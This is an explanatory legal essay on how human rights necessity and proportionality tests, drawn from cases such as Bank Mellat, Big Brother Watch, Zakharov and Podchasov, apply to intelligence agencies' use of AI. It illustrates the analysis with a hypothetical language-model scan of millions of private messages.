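# Applying human rights necessity and proportionality tests to national security uses of AI

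## What the necessity and proportionality tests are and whom they bind

Necessity and proportionality are the tests that human rights courts use to decide whether a state may limit a person's rights for a public purpose. A state that opens private letters to catch spies must show that it needed to open them and that the gain outweighed the harm. The tests grew out of human rights treaties, chiefly the European Convention on Human Rights (1950) and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), and decades of judgments interpreting them.

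Security agencies and armed forces now use AI in ways that raise the same questions. They use it to search intercepted communications and summarise the results, build profiles of people from scattered records, match faces on camera against watchlists and, in war, recommend people and places to attack.

### How a qualified right works

Some rights are absolute. The European Court of Human Rights has refused to relax the ban on torture, for example, even when governments pleaded national security. The right to private life is qualified, meaning that a state may limit it on certain conditions. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone a right to respect for private and family life, home and correspondence. It forbids any "interference by a public authority" with that right unless the interference is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society"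 for one of its listed purposes. The first is national security, and the others are public safety, the country's economic well-being, the prevention of disorder or crime, and the protection of health or morals or of other people's rights.

An interference is any act by a state that limits the right, and the threshold is low. A security service interferes with Article 8 merely by storing information about someone's private life, according to the Council of Europe's *Privacy and data protection; Freedom of Expression and Freedom of Assembly*, a guide to AI and human rights from the organisation to which the Convention states belong. So the finding of an interference settles little by itself. It obliges the state to justify what it did, and the justification runs through a fixed series of questions. Duroy and Scheinin (2026), in *National Security as Exception*, draw the series from the accumulated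 decisions of human rights courts and UN bodies:

1. **Is the essence of the right untouched?** The essence is the core that no aim, national security included, can justify breaching.
2. **Is there a legal basis?** Domestic law must authorise the measure, in terms clear enough for people to foresee when the state might use it.
3. **Is there a legitimate aim?** The measure must serve a purpose for which the treaty allows limits on the right.
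4. **Is the measure necessary?** It must actually help to achieve the aim, and no less intrusive option may be available that would achieve the same thing.
5. **Is it proportionate?** The benefit towards the aim must be greater than the damage to rights.

A measure must pass every test. The tests for essence, legal basis and legitimate aim have yes-or-no answers, and a state that fails one cannot make up for it with a large benefit elsewhere. Proportionality weighs benefit against harm, so the result depends on how much of each the evidence supports. In practice, the legitimate aim test is the easiest to satisfy. Duroy and Scheinin observe that merely invoking a legitimate aim is usually enough, and the Strasbourg Court's registry notes that the judges "invariably" accept the fight against terrorism as one.

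Live face recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, shows how the questions apply in practice. Murray (2020), in *Using Human Rights Law to Inform States' Decisions to Deploy AI*, imagines police who want to use it at border posts. Preventing crime would be too broad an objective to test whether the cameras are needed, because it covers all of policing. Spotting suspected members of banned terrorist organisations is specific enough. But border officers already check every traveller's identity, which seems a less intrusive way to do this. The police can reply that a trained member of such a group may carry false papers and stay calm under questioning, so a camera could catch someone the officer would let through. Whether that reply succeeds depends on facts such as whether the police have good enough photographs of the people they are looking for. Without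 them, the cameras would increase intrusion but do little to help find suspects.

The essence question is the least settled of the five. Duroy and Scheinin place the core of privacy in a person's freedom to choose what to share and with whom, at least where the information is intimate (thoughts, affections, health) or passes within a protected relationship, such as that between patient and doctor. They argue that mass surveillance without individual suspicion breaches this core, and that no security benefit could then justify it. The Strasbourg Court moved partway toward this position in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), when it held that a Russian law giving the security services access to the content of everybody's internet communications impaired "the very essence" of the right. But the Court tied this finding to the lack of sufficient safeguards, which leaves open whether a system of general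 access with better safeguards might be permissible.

The European Court of Human Rights usually organizes its judgments under three headings (law, legitimate aim, and necessity in a democratic society) rather than five separate questions, and it treats proportionality as part of necessity. Duroy and Scheinin complain that in recent cases on mass surveillance, including *Big Brother Watch* (2021), the Court examined the legal framework but largely accepted necessity and proportionality without examining them.

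### The British version: *Bank Mellat*

National courts word the questions in their own ways. The British wording, the most widely quoted in writing on AI and surveillance in the UK, comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In October 2009 the Treasury had ordered everyone in the UK financial sector to stop doing business with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The bank sued, and the court set the order aside.

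Lord Sumption, who wrote the lead judgment, asked four questions. Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right? Is the measure rationally connected to the objective? Could the government have used a less intrusive measure? Given how severe the consequences are, is there "a fair balance" between what the individual loses and what the community gains? Lord Reed, who dissented on the result, asked much the same questions and traced them to *R v Oakes*, a 1986 Canadian judgment (UK Human Rights Blog, *An ABC on proportionality*, 2013).

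The four British questions cover most of the tests in the international series. The importance of the objective corresponds to legitimate aim but is slightly stricter, because a purpose can be on the treaty's list and still not be important enough in a particular case. Rational connection and the less intrusive measure together correspond to necessity, and fair balance corresponds to proportionality. Legal basis is not among the four because Article 8 expressly requires it separately, and essence has no counterpart at all.

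Lord Reed asked whether a less intrusive measure was available "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective". In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a case on sanctions against Russia, the UK Supreme Court restated the question without the word "unacceptably". On Lord Reed's version, a government may have to accept some loss of effectiveness if the alternative is much less intrusive. Read literally, the 2025 version lets a government reject any alternative that is even slightly less effective. The difference could matter a good deal for AI, because an agency that can search everything will nearly always be able to say that searching less would find less.

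*Bank Mellat* also shows how far judges can differ while asking the same questions. They split five to four on proportionality. The majority thought the risk that a bank might help to finance weapons was inherent in banking and no greater at Bank Mellat than at comparable banks, so singling it out was arbitrary. The minority thought there were good reasons for the choice and that the Treasury deserved wide latitude in such matters. Critics see such disagreement as a general weakness. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023) cites a study which found that legal experts' existing policy preferences appeared to affect whether they judged an action proportionate. The usual defence is that the test's structure at least shows where judges disagree, which in *Bank Mellat* was over the singling out of one bank and how far to trust the Treasury's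 judgement.

Janjeva and her colleagues interviewed 14 people, including government and police lawyers, and noticed that they used "necessary" in two senses. Sometimes it meant that there was a "pressing social need" for action, which concerns the importance of the goal. At other times it meant that no less intrusive means was available, which concerns the choice of tool. An agency can easily establish one without the other. For example, stopping a bombing is a pressing social need, but that alone doesn't show that the agency needs a language model to read everyone's messages to do it.

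### Three strengths of "necessary"

How much a state has to prove also depends on which form of the word applies. There are three, in rising order of strictness.

The ordinary form of the necessity test is "necessary in a democratic society". The classic explanation of this phrase comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Handyside case* (1976), about an English publisher whose book for schoolchildren, the *Little Red Schoolbook*, was seized and destroyed by the authorities as obscene. The case concerned freedom of expression, but Article 8 uses the same phrase. The Court held that "necessary" is less strict than "indispensable" but stricter than "useful", "reasonable" or "desirable". It also contrasted the word with stronger wordings elsewhere in the Convention.

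The Court found, by thirteen votes to one, no breach of free expression. The dissenter, Judge Mosler, pointed out that the seizure had stopped less than 10% of the print run and the rest had reached the public, so the measure could never have protected anyone. He accepted that a sensible measure may fail through bad luck and still have been necessary, but he thought this one was bound to fail from the start. His objection is worth keeping in mind for any surveillance system whose operators assume it is useful but have never measured whether it is.

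The state may use secret surveillance powers only so far as they are "strictly necessary" for safeguarding democratic institutions. Showing that a measure would be helpful is not enough. The words "strictly necessary" do not appear in Article 8. The Strasbourg Court added them because people cannot easily challenge what they do not know about, and because a secret system set up to protect democracy may, in the Court's phrase, "undermine or even destroy" it. How strictly judges apply this test to mass interception is disputed. *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016) was much more demanding than *Big Brother Watch*.

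Article 2 of the Convention, on the right to life, permits lethal force only when it is no more than "absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot or insurrection. National security is not on that list. A government can cite it to justify reading a suspect's messages, but to justify shooting him it must give a more concrete reason, such as protecting people he is about to attack. In armed conflict, the law of war also applies and has its own tests.

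### The margin of appreciation

The margin of appreciation is the room for judgement that the Strasbourg Court leaves to national authorities. In *Handyside*, the judges reasoned that European countries had no common view on public morals, particularly where children were concerned, so each state should have some latitude to decide what was necessary to protect morals. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's summary of the case (2017), the judges still treated necessity as a strict criterion. The member states have since amended the Convention to include the margin.

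States have a wide margin of appreciation on national security. The Council of Europe says they may choose how to protect it, within broad limits, provided they have adequate and effective guarantees against abuse. Judges still apply the tests when the margin is wide, but they check a government's case less closely. Duroy and Scheinin think that in practice the wide margin has come close to removing the tests for Western European governments, while states such as Russia and Hungary get much less benefit of the doubt. Other scholars defend the judges' restraint as proper respect for national institutions, which know more about the threats they face.

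*Shvidler* sensibly varies how much courts defer to ministers from question to question. The judges gave ministers a wide margin on whether sanctions would help to restrain Russia, because ministers have the expertise, the secret information and the democratic responsibility. They gave ministers no special standing on how the sanctions affected Mr Shvidler and his family, which a court can assess for itself. Whether the balance was fair also remained a question for the court, which could find a measure disproportionate even if the minister had considered everything relevant and reached a rational decision. Applied to AI surveillance, the same reasoning would have judges defer much more to an agency on how dangerous a terrorist network is than on how intrusive it is to have a machine go through a stranger's correspondence.

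### Who has to comply

The European Convention binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, whose governments must obey the Strasbourg Court's judgments. Russia left in 2022, though the Court still decides cases about its earlier conduct. In the UK, the Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for any public authority to act incompatibly with a Convention right, which is how cases like *Shvidler* come before British judges. EU member states also answer to the EU Court of Justice when they act within the scope of EU law. That court applies the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which expressly protects the essence of each right.

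The Covenant binds many more states, including the United States since 1992. Article 17 prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy and does not list legitimate aims, but Murray thinks the reasoning of the Strasbourg cases broadly applies to it because both treaties aim to protect people from arbitrary power. The UN Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the Covenant, took a similar view when it reviewed American surveillance in 2014. It called on the United States to ensure that any interference with privacy met the principles of legality, proportionality and necessity, whatever the nationality or location of the person under surveillance.

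The Committee can criticise a government but cannot give a binding judgment against it. When the United States ratified the Covenant, it declared that the treaty's main provisions would not take effect in American courts by themselves, and it has long maintained that the Covenant does not govern what it does outside its own territory. The Committee considers an American agency bound by these tests when it intercepts foreigners' communications abroad, but the US government does not.

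Neither treaty directly binds companies. Article 8 restricts interference "by a public authority", and a firm that sells a language model to an intelligence service is not ordinarily one. If the service uses the model unlawfully, the state is responsible for the violation and cannot shift the blame to its supplier. States must also protect people from harm by private parties, which may require them to regulate such firms. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should also check their own effects on human rights, but the principles do not have the force of a treaty.

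## Splitting an AI surveillance system into stages and finding each interference

Courts apply the necessity and proportionality tests to an interference with a right, and an AI surveillance system usually involves several, so the analysis starts by listing the system's steps. The agency collects messages, builds or buys a model, runs it, shows the results to its staff and keeps some of the data. Each step may limit someone's right to private life, and different steps affect different people. An agency with a good reason to show an analyst one suspect's messages may have no good reason to keep everyone else's for five years.

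In a hypothetical case, an agency wants to use a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) to search the private messages of 20 million people for terrorist plots. The agency starts with no particular suspects. Of these people, 200 are planning attacks. The model flags 90% of the plotters, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else (false positives).

### The four stages in *Big Brother Watch*

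The usual list of steps comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). Charities, companies and individuals brought the case after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 about British and American surveillance. It concerned bulk interception, which means collecting the communications of many people, most of them under no suspicion, in order to search them. The judges allowed the practice in principle, subject to safeguards, and described four stages:

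1. The agency intercepts communications in bulk and stores them for a time, along with data about who contacted whom, when and from where.
2. It applies selectors, which are search terms or identifiers such as an email address, to pick items out of the store. Software does most of this.
3. Analysts examine what the selectors have picked out.
4. The agency keeps the results and uses them, for example in a report or by passing them to a foreign service.

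The British government accepted that it had interfered with the applicants' rights, but argued that the only meaningful interference came when it selected messages for examination. The judges held instead that Article 8 applies at every stage and that the interference grows from one to the next. Intercepting a message and discarding it at once is a fairly minor matter. Storing it is already an interference, even if it is in a coded form that only a computer can process and only a few people can interpret. Safeguards are needed most at the end, when analysts read the content.

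The judgment also records a parliamentary committee's 2015 description of how GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, sifted its material. One system compared traffic with a list of identifiers belonging to known targets and automatically discarded anything that did not match. Another dropped the material least likely to be useful, ran complex searches on the rest and produced an index. Analysts could open only the items on that index. They read a very small proportion of what the first system collected, and GCHQ lacked the capacity to read everything.

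That shortage of readers protected people, intentionally or not. A language model removes much of the shortage. In the invented case, the software does for 20 million people at the second stage much of what the Court expected analysts to do for a few at the third. The judges had search terms in mind when they ranked automated selection below human examination, and they did not have to decide where to rank software that works out what a message means.

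### What the public knows about agencies' use of AI

Public evidence of how intelligence agencies use AI is patchy. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, which the campaign group published in November 2026, looks mainly at the UK. It concludes that agencies appear to use AI to gather and make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, and that the tools can likely analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict people's movements and identify targets. These conclusions are tentative because the group had to piece them together from leaked documents, cryptic procurement requests and official statements. Some of the firmest evidence comes from the agencies' own chiefs. In 2024 the then heads of the CIA and MI6 wrote that their services used AI to summarise material, generate ideas and find key information in large amounts of data.

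In *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, Horsley (2026), New Zealand's intelligence inspector, summarises a classified review of the country's two agencies. Neither had let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. They used it for jobs such as triaging large or unstructured collections of data before a person analysed them. This is somewhat reassuring, but the summary leaves out technical details, and "triage" could cover anything from sorting documents by language to ranking people by how suspicious they look. Horsley adds that when an agency uses AI in covert surveillance, the warrant authorises the intrusion and "not the use of AI as such". Under that approach, whoever grants the warrant needs to know whether the AI makes the intrusion larger.

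The most detailed evidence comes from Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let agencies target foreigners abroad through American companies and networks without individual court orders. Agencies also collected the messages of Americans who were in touch with those targets. Congress let Section 702 expire on June 12, 2026, but according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check*, authorised surveillance can continue until the court certifications run out in March 2027.

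*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the *Texas Law Review*, examines two approvals by the specialised court that supervises this surveillance. In 2023 the court accepted new procedures that let the National Security Agency (NSA) process Section 702 data automatically. In 2024 it accepted a CIA system that mines the data as it arrives and supplies results when an analyst chooses to include it in a search. The government has blacked out the technical details, but the note's best guess is that the tools resemble a search engine with a language model inside. Such a model turns each document and the analyst's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The search returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's, so an analyst who asks about bomb-making could find a message that never mentions bombs.

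This evidence shows software processing intercepted material before anyone has asked a question about it, though not an agency running a language model over a whole population's messages. That early processing is enough to make the legal status of machine reading a practical problem.

### Does it matter if only a machine reads the message?

Storing private messages is enough to count as an interference under the European Convention, so there is little doubt that one exists. The dispute is over how much automated reading of the messages adds to the seriousness of the interference. A government has good reason to argue that the reading adds almost nothing, because a minor interference is much easier to justify than a serious one.

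British judges have taken that view of face recognition. In *Bridges* (2020), which Janjeva and colleagues discuss, a man complained about South Wales Police's use of live face recognition on two occasions. The Court of Appeal called the effect on his rights "negligible", and did not give it more weight because the cameras had also scanned everybody else. On this reasoning, the system materially intrudes on someone's privacy only if it flags a possible match and an officer then looks at it. Some of the people Janjeva's team interviewed took the same view of automated analysis generally. One government lawyer stressed that no human takes in the content in the early stages. AI could even reduce the overall intrusion if it leaves staff with fewer irrelevant messages to read.

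The American surveillance court reached a similar result. It found that automated processing intruded very little compared with human review and might sometimes protect people. For example, one NSA system extracts smaller datasets from the main pool, and these are less likely to include information about Americans. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* argues that automated processing intrudes so little because information is inert while it stays inside an automated system. On this theory, privacy is at stake only when something comes out that others can observe, whether or not a human is involved. The court gave the example of an algorithm that puts someone on a no-fly list without any human decision, which plainly harms that person.

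This theory gives the invented agency only limited help, because its model outputs a list of suspects. The NSA's definition of "processing" excludes anything that "presents information for human inspection", and the court treats the whole chain from search term to result as a single action. By that reasoning, a model that scans messages and outputs names is conducting a search, which has to meet the rules for searches. The American approvals cover preparing data for searching, so they support the agency, if at all, only for the people the model doesn't flag.

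Critics think even those people suffer a real intrusion. Janjeva and colleagues report one view from earlier research that the harm lies in collecting, storing and processing the data, so it makes no difference whether an algorithm or a person does the processing. This seems too strong, because most people would mind a police officer reading their love letters more than a spam filter scanning them.

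The argument from inference is harder to answer. A face recognition camera checks only whether each passer-by's face is on the list, whereas a language model can draw conclusions that the writer never stated. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) cites studies in which language models accurately inferred people's political ideology and demographic traits from text that did not disclose them. In others, models matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in a set of interviews, even though the publishers had redacted identifying details. If the agency's system stores such a conclusion beside a name, the state holds something about that person that they chose not to write down.

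Another argument is that everyone whose messages go through the model risks being wrongly flagged, including the great majority who pass. In remarks at a UN Human Rights Council event, Privacy International objected that AI assessments "turn individuals into suspects", and argued that a probabilistic prediction should not by itself count as reasonable suspicion. According to Just Security, a wrong flag in the United States could lead to a refused immigration benefit, a place on a watchlist that is nearly impossible to challenge, extra checks at the border or a visit from an officer. People may also write less freely if they know about the system. In *Big Brother Watch*, the Law Society warned that interception could have a severe chilling effect on what clients tell their lawyers.

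On balance, "negligible" fits a system that makes one narrow comparison and deletes the data at once. One of the lawyers in Janjeva's study linked the *Bridges* finding to automatic deletion. The word fits much less well where the model interprets everything a person has written and the agency keeps either the messages or the model's conclusions. *Big Brother Watch* allows for this distinction. The judges said that the need for safeguards is highest "where information about a particular person will be analysed" or where an analyst examines the content. A government would reply that they meant human analysis in both cases. But the judges also said that their approach matched an earlier finding by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. That finding located the main interference where agencies accessed or processed stored personal data, and running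 the model is a form of processing.

### Training the model and searching the data again

An AI system may interfere with people's rights before interception, the first of the four stages. A model learns from examples, and the most useful ones for the invented agency would be real messages from past investigations. These include messages from suspects' friends, relatives and colleagues, and from people the agency eventually cleared.

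American rules show how hard this is to classify. According to Feldman (2026), *The Collection Fallacy*, the duties to limit storage, searching and sharing begin when an agency "collects" information, which usually means when one of its components receives it. Under interim guidance that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in November 2024, acquiring a commercial model does not by itself count as collecting the personal data in its training set. An agency that trains a model further on information about Americans must follow all the usual rules. Feldman argues that those rules make no sense for a trained model, because it holds no copy of the documents, only changed numerical weights, in which nobody can look up or delete a single record. He expects cautious agencies to stop building their own models and rely on commercial ones that they cannot properly inspect.

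Feldman is probably right that deletion rules written for filing systems fit model weights badly. But a human rights analysis also has to consider the training messages, which the agency must gather and hold. Janjeva and colleagues note that it may need to keep them longer than ordinary operational data. Models also sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, especially ones that appeared often or were unusual. Feldman thinks agencies can increasingly manage this by adding noise during training, filtering outputs and testing for leaks. Until they have done so, it is hard to say that the model has kept nothing private. A model with a search tool attached is less difficult, since the records stay in an ordinary database where the old deletion rules still apply.

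Some of Janjeva's interviewees saw training a model as less intrusive than drawing conclusions about a person in a live investigation, and an agency might justify training by showing that a better model would later let it collect less data. That is a reason to count training as a separate step with its own justification. But the reduction is only a forecast when the agency takes the training data, and the people in that data may not be the ones who benefit.

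Late in the process, an agency can run new searches on data it already holds. In the UK, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires that selecting intercepted content for examination be necessary and proportionate "in all the circumstances", which Janjeva and colleagues read as calling for a fresh assessment each time. American courts disagree about whether such searches need their own assessment under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The Second Circuit appeals court held in *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019) that searching Section 702 data for information about an American must be assessed separately. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, the trial court went further and required a warrant, even where the original interception was lawful. The surveillance court treats such searches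 as part of a programme that it has already found reasonable.

Software can also blur what counts as a search. The surveillance court objected to FBI filtering tools that let staff choose from lists of people who had been in contact with foreign targets. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, told The American Prospect (2026) that it remained unclear how analysts picked out particular Americans from the lists. With a language model, a second search takes almost no effort. The hypothetical agency could collect messages to find bombers and later use the same model to identify people likely to organise a protest. That would be a different kind of interference, even though the agency collected nothing new.

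One system's output can also lead to the use of another. A flag from the message reader might prompt the agency to collect someone's phone records, and a second model might then use those records to predict where the person will go. Janjeva and colleagues found that proportionality assessments are made case by case, and recommended that agencies map how their systems connect and track the cumulative intrusion. One interviewee described "cocktails of techniques" whose combined effect exceeds the sum of the parts. A list of separate steps can hide this combined effect, so it needs an entry for the links between them.

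### Data that the agency buys or finds in public

An agency can avoid interception law by buying its data. Just Security describes a large American market in records that phone apps and data brokers gather. US Special Operations Command reportedly bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. The database includes some people's browsing history and the contents of their communications.

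In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court required the government to get a warrant before compelling phone companies to hand over a week of location records, and in June 2026 it extended the rule to shorter periods. The government maintains that the rule does not apply when it buys the records. The Pentagon does not count these purchases as mass domestic surveillance. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban some of them, but the Senate did not take it up.

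AI makes such data more revealing. Earlier software joined datasets by matching a shared identifier, such as a name or telephone number, after analysts had sorted the material into categories. A language model can take in unsorted posts, transcripts and reports, and can sometimes recognise a person from the style and substance of the writing alone, so datasets that looked anonymous when a broker sold them may not stay anonymous. Public social media posts raise the same problem. In early 2025 the US government reportedly used AI to review student visa holders' accounts, according to Privacy International.

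Buying data changes which domestic statute applies, but it does not remove the interference under Article 8. The Strasbourg Court asks whether a public authority holds information about someone's private life, and buying that information from a data broker does not change the answer. Purchases are harder to review in practice because they may leave only a contract, whereas interception usually leaves a warrant.

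### The invented case, step by step

Suppose that the agency trains its model on old case files, stores all the messages it collects and adds bought location records for anyone the model flags. The list of interferences then looks like this:

| Step | What happens | Whose rights it touches | How serious it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The agency adjusts the model using messages from past investigations | Former suspects and everyone who wrote to them | Moderate, and higher if the model can reproduce their words |
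| Collection and storage | The agency copies and keeps the messages | All 20 million people, and outsiders who write to them | Minor if it discards them at once, and growing the longer it keeps them |
| Machine reading | The model interprets each message and looks for signs of a plot | The same people | Disputed: slight if it leaves no record, substantial if the agency stores its conclusions |
| Examination | Analysts open the messages of flagged people | 180 plotters, about 20,000 innocent people, and those they write to | High |
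| Adding bought data | The agency combines messages with location records | The flagged people and those they meet | High, because the result is a profile of a life |
| Keeping, sharing and reuse | The agency passes flags to police or border officers and runs new searches | The flagged people, and everyone else while the full store exists | High for flagged people, and rising for the others with each new purpose |

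The agency's design choices could change several of these entries. If it deleted unflagged messages within minutes and recorded nothing about their authors, the interference with nearly 20 million people would shrink considerably. But if one of the 20 plotters the model is assumed to miss later came to light, the agency could not go back to that person's unflagged messages.

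## Deciding how strict the test must be

The agency in the hypothetical case has to justify each of those steps, and how strong its reasons must be depends on which line of judgments a court follows. Some decisions of the European Court of Human Rights would require the agency to show grounds for suspecting a particular person before it reads anything. Others would let it collect the messages of people it has no reason to suspect, as long as the system has enough safeguards. An agency that starts without suspects fails the stricter test almost immediately, so most of its case depends on which test the court applies.

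### Suspicion before surveillance: *Zakharov* and *Szabó and Vissy*

Roman Zakharov, a Russian publisher, sued mobile phone operators over equipment that the Ministry of Communications had ordered them to install. The equipment gave the security services and the police direct access to every customer's calls, and the ministry prohibited it from logging interceptions. The Russian courts dismissed his claim because he had not proved that anyone had listened to his calls. He could hardly have proved this, since Russia did not tell people when it had intercepted their calls. EU Law Analysis (2015), a legal blog, presented the case as a sign of whether the Strasbourg Court would take a hard line on mass surveillance after the Snowden leaks.

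In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a breach of Article 8. Under paragraph 260, the person or body authorising an interception must be able to check that there is a reasonable suspicion, meaning facts that suggest this particular person is planning or committing a crime, or has committed one, or is doing something else that warrants surveillance, such as endangering national security. They must also check whether the interception is necessary and proportionate, for example by asking whether something less intrusive would work. Under paragraph 264, the authorisation must identify a specific person or a single set of premises.

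Russian law already required a judge's approval, but notes by Russian district courts showed that applications often arrived with no supporting material and that the judges never asked for any. Some orders covered every phone call in the area where a crime had taken place. The security services could also bypass the judges because they had direct access to phone lines. Nobody outside the services could refuse an unlawful request, as a phone company can when it has to see a warrant before opening a line. The European Court of Human Rights called such a system "particularly prone to abuse" (paragraph 270).

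The suspicion requirement is somewhat flexible. Police may sometimes intercept the calls of someone who is not a suspect but might know about a crime (paragraph 245), and a law need not list every kind of national security threat in advance (paragraph 247). Even then, the surveillance starts from someone connected by known facts to a crime or a threat.

*Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016) carried this approach into counter-terrorism. Two employees of a watchdog organisation that criticised the Hungarian government challenged a law that let counter-terrorism police secretly search homes, open post and record electronic communications with the approval of the justice minister rather than a judge. An application could describe its subjects as "a range of persons", and the Strasbourg judges feared that this might include anybody (paragraph 67). The government argued that national security decisions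 are political and that nobody could write legal criteria precise enough for a judge to apply. The judges answered that a minister might be better placed than a judge to deal with operational matters, but not to decide whether surveillance was strictly necessary.

Under paragraph 73, secret surveillance must be strictly necessary both in general, for safeguarding democratic institutions, and in particular, "for the obtaining of vital intelligence in an individual operation". A parliament can do much to meet the general condition by debating whether the police need such a power. The particular condition requires someone to examine the actual request and ask what this interception would reveal that the police badly need to know.

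A commentary on the website Just Security read the case as confirmation that states need a reasonable suspicion. The text mostly supports this reading. In paragraph 71 the judges wanted enough facts to assess the need for surveillance "on the basis of an individual suspicion regarding the target person". But the test refers to an individual operation rather than an individual person, so a government could argue that it covers searching a large body of messages for the accomplices of a known cell. The judges also called mass monitoring "a natural consequence" of modern terrorism (paragraph 68). They thought the existing safeguards would need strengthening in response, but left that for another case because Hungary had failed even the existing ones (paragraph 70). *Szabó and Vissy* therefore does not decide whether mass interception could ever pass the test.

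### Bulk interception allowed in principle: *Big Brother Watch* and *Centrum för rättvisa*

In May 2021 the Grand Chamber, the panel of seventeen judges that hears the Strasbourg Court's most important cases, decided *Big Brother Watch* and *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* on the same day. A Swedish legal charity had brought the second case against its own country's interception of cross-border signals. In both cases the Grand Chamber held that a state may run a bulk interception system, and that national authorities have a wide margin of appreciation in deciding whether they need one.

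The European Court of Human Rights based its reasoning mainly on the nature of the threat. Terrorists, traffickers and hostile states work through international networks and use technology that hides their communications. Some attacks, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, happen only online, so agencies have to look for them there. The Court therefore described bulk interception as "a valuable technological capacity to identify new threats" (paragraph 323).

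The judges then explained why rules for targeted surveillance would not fit bulk interception (paragraphs 344 to 346). Bulk interception mostly concerns communications that cross borders, and its stated purpose is often to watch people abroad whom the state could not otherwise watch. Agencies use it mainly for foreign intelligence and early warning, whereas the older cases were mostly about investigating crimes. The agency runs selectors over whatever passes along the cables it has chosen, rather than tapping anyone's phone, and may examine only what matches.

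Requiring reasonable suspicion would make little sense when an agency is trying to find out whom to suspect. The Grand Chamber replaced the old list of safeguards with eight criteria for bulk systems, and none of them requires suspicion of the person whose messages the agency collects.

The United Kingdom still lost. According to ROL Platform's *UK violated human rights by bulk intercepting regime*, the judges found unanimously that its bulk interception regime and its rules for getting communications data from phone and internet companies had both breached Article 8. By twelve votes to five, they accepted its arrangements for requesting intercepted material from foreign agencies. The interception regime had three basic defects. A government minister issued the warrants without authorisation from an independent body. Warrant applications did not include the categories of selectors that analysts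 would use. Analysts could use a selector tied to an individual, such as an email address, without prior internal approval. The judges also found that the regimes gave journalists' confidential material too little protection. Sweden also lost, although its regime had fewer faults.

These judgments allow a state to intercept communications in bulk, but not in the way the British had. They also depend heavily on the surveillance being foreign. British law at the time barred analysts from selecting intercepted material by reference to anyone known to be in the British Islands, and Swedish law excluded signals whose sender and recipient were both in Sweden. Eliza Watt, writing for Strasbourg Observers (2021), described the result as a split between the standards for domestic and foreign surveillance. People abroad still have some protection. In a later case the Court held that people outside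 the UK could rely on *Big Brother Watch* against the UK, according to Privacy International's *Judgment says that UK cannot digitally spy on people outside its borders*.

Under this split, the invented agency would have much weaker reasons for relaxing the suspicion requirement if its 20 million people were its own country's residents, writing mostly to each other. The state can investigate its residents with ordinary warrants, searches and interviews. The agency may not know whom to investigate, but that is true of most crimes before they happen, and the Court has never treated it as a reason to read everybody's domestic letters.

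### Generalised access to content: *Podchasov*

In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that a surveillance law impaired the essence of the right to private life. The facts show how far a law has to go to do that. Russia required messaging services to keep the content of all messages for six months and the data about them for a year. The services had to give the security services access to both, and whatever was needed to decrypt them. In July 2017 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, demanded the means to read the messages of six Telegram users it suspected of terrorism. The six had switched on end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. Telegram refused, saying that it could not unlock their messages without weakening the encryption for everyone. One Moscow court fined the company and another ordered it blocked.

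Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user in the Siberian city of Barnaul, and 34 others challenged the demand. The government replied that nobody had shown that the services had read his messages, and that the services had court approval for the six accounts. It added that terrorists had used Telegram's secret chats to coordinate an attack in St Petersburg in April 2017 and another that the authorities prevented that December.

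The European Court of Human Rights looked separately at storage, access and decryption. The storage duty covered everyone, including people under no suspicion, and the judges called the interference "exceptionally wide-ranging and serious" (paragraph 70). The security services had the same kind of direct access that the Court had condemned in *Zakharov* (paragraphs 72 and 73). The Court found the duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages disproportionate because it risked exposing all users to reach a few (paragraphs 77 to 79). The judges noted calls for other ways of investigating, and the organisations that intervened had suggested examining seized devices, guessing passwords or hacking a particular suspect's phone.

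The finding about essence, in paragraph 80, covers laws that let the authorities access the content of people's electronic messages "on a generalised basis and without sufficient safeguards". The last three words leave open whether a better-designed system could be acceptable. Duroy and Scheinin doubt that the safeguards in the Court's usual test would be enough, because the judges could have stopped after finding that Russia failed that test, as they did in *Zakharov*, but went on to make a finding about essence.

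Russia, unlike Britain, stored everything, gave its security services direct access to the stored data and had no effective supervision of what they did with it. These differences separate the two cases more clearly than the distinction between metadata (who wrote to whom, when and from where) and content. Duroy and Scheinin raise that distinction as a possible explanation but doubt it, since precise location records can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic. The facts also blur the distinction, because the British regime intercepted the messages themselves along with the data about them.

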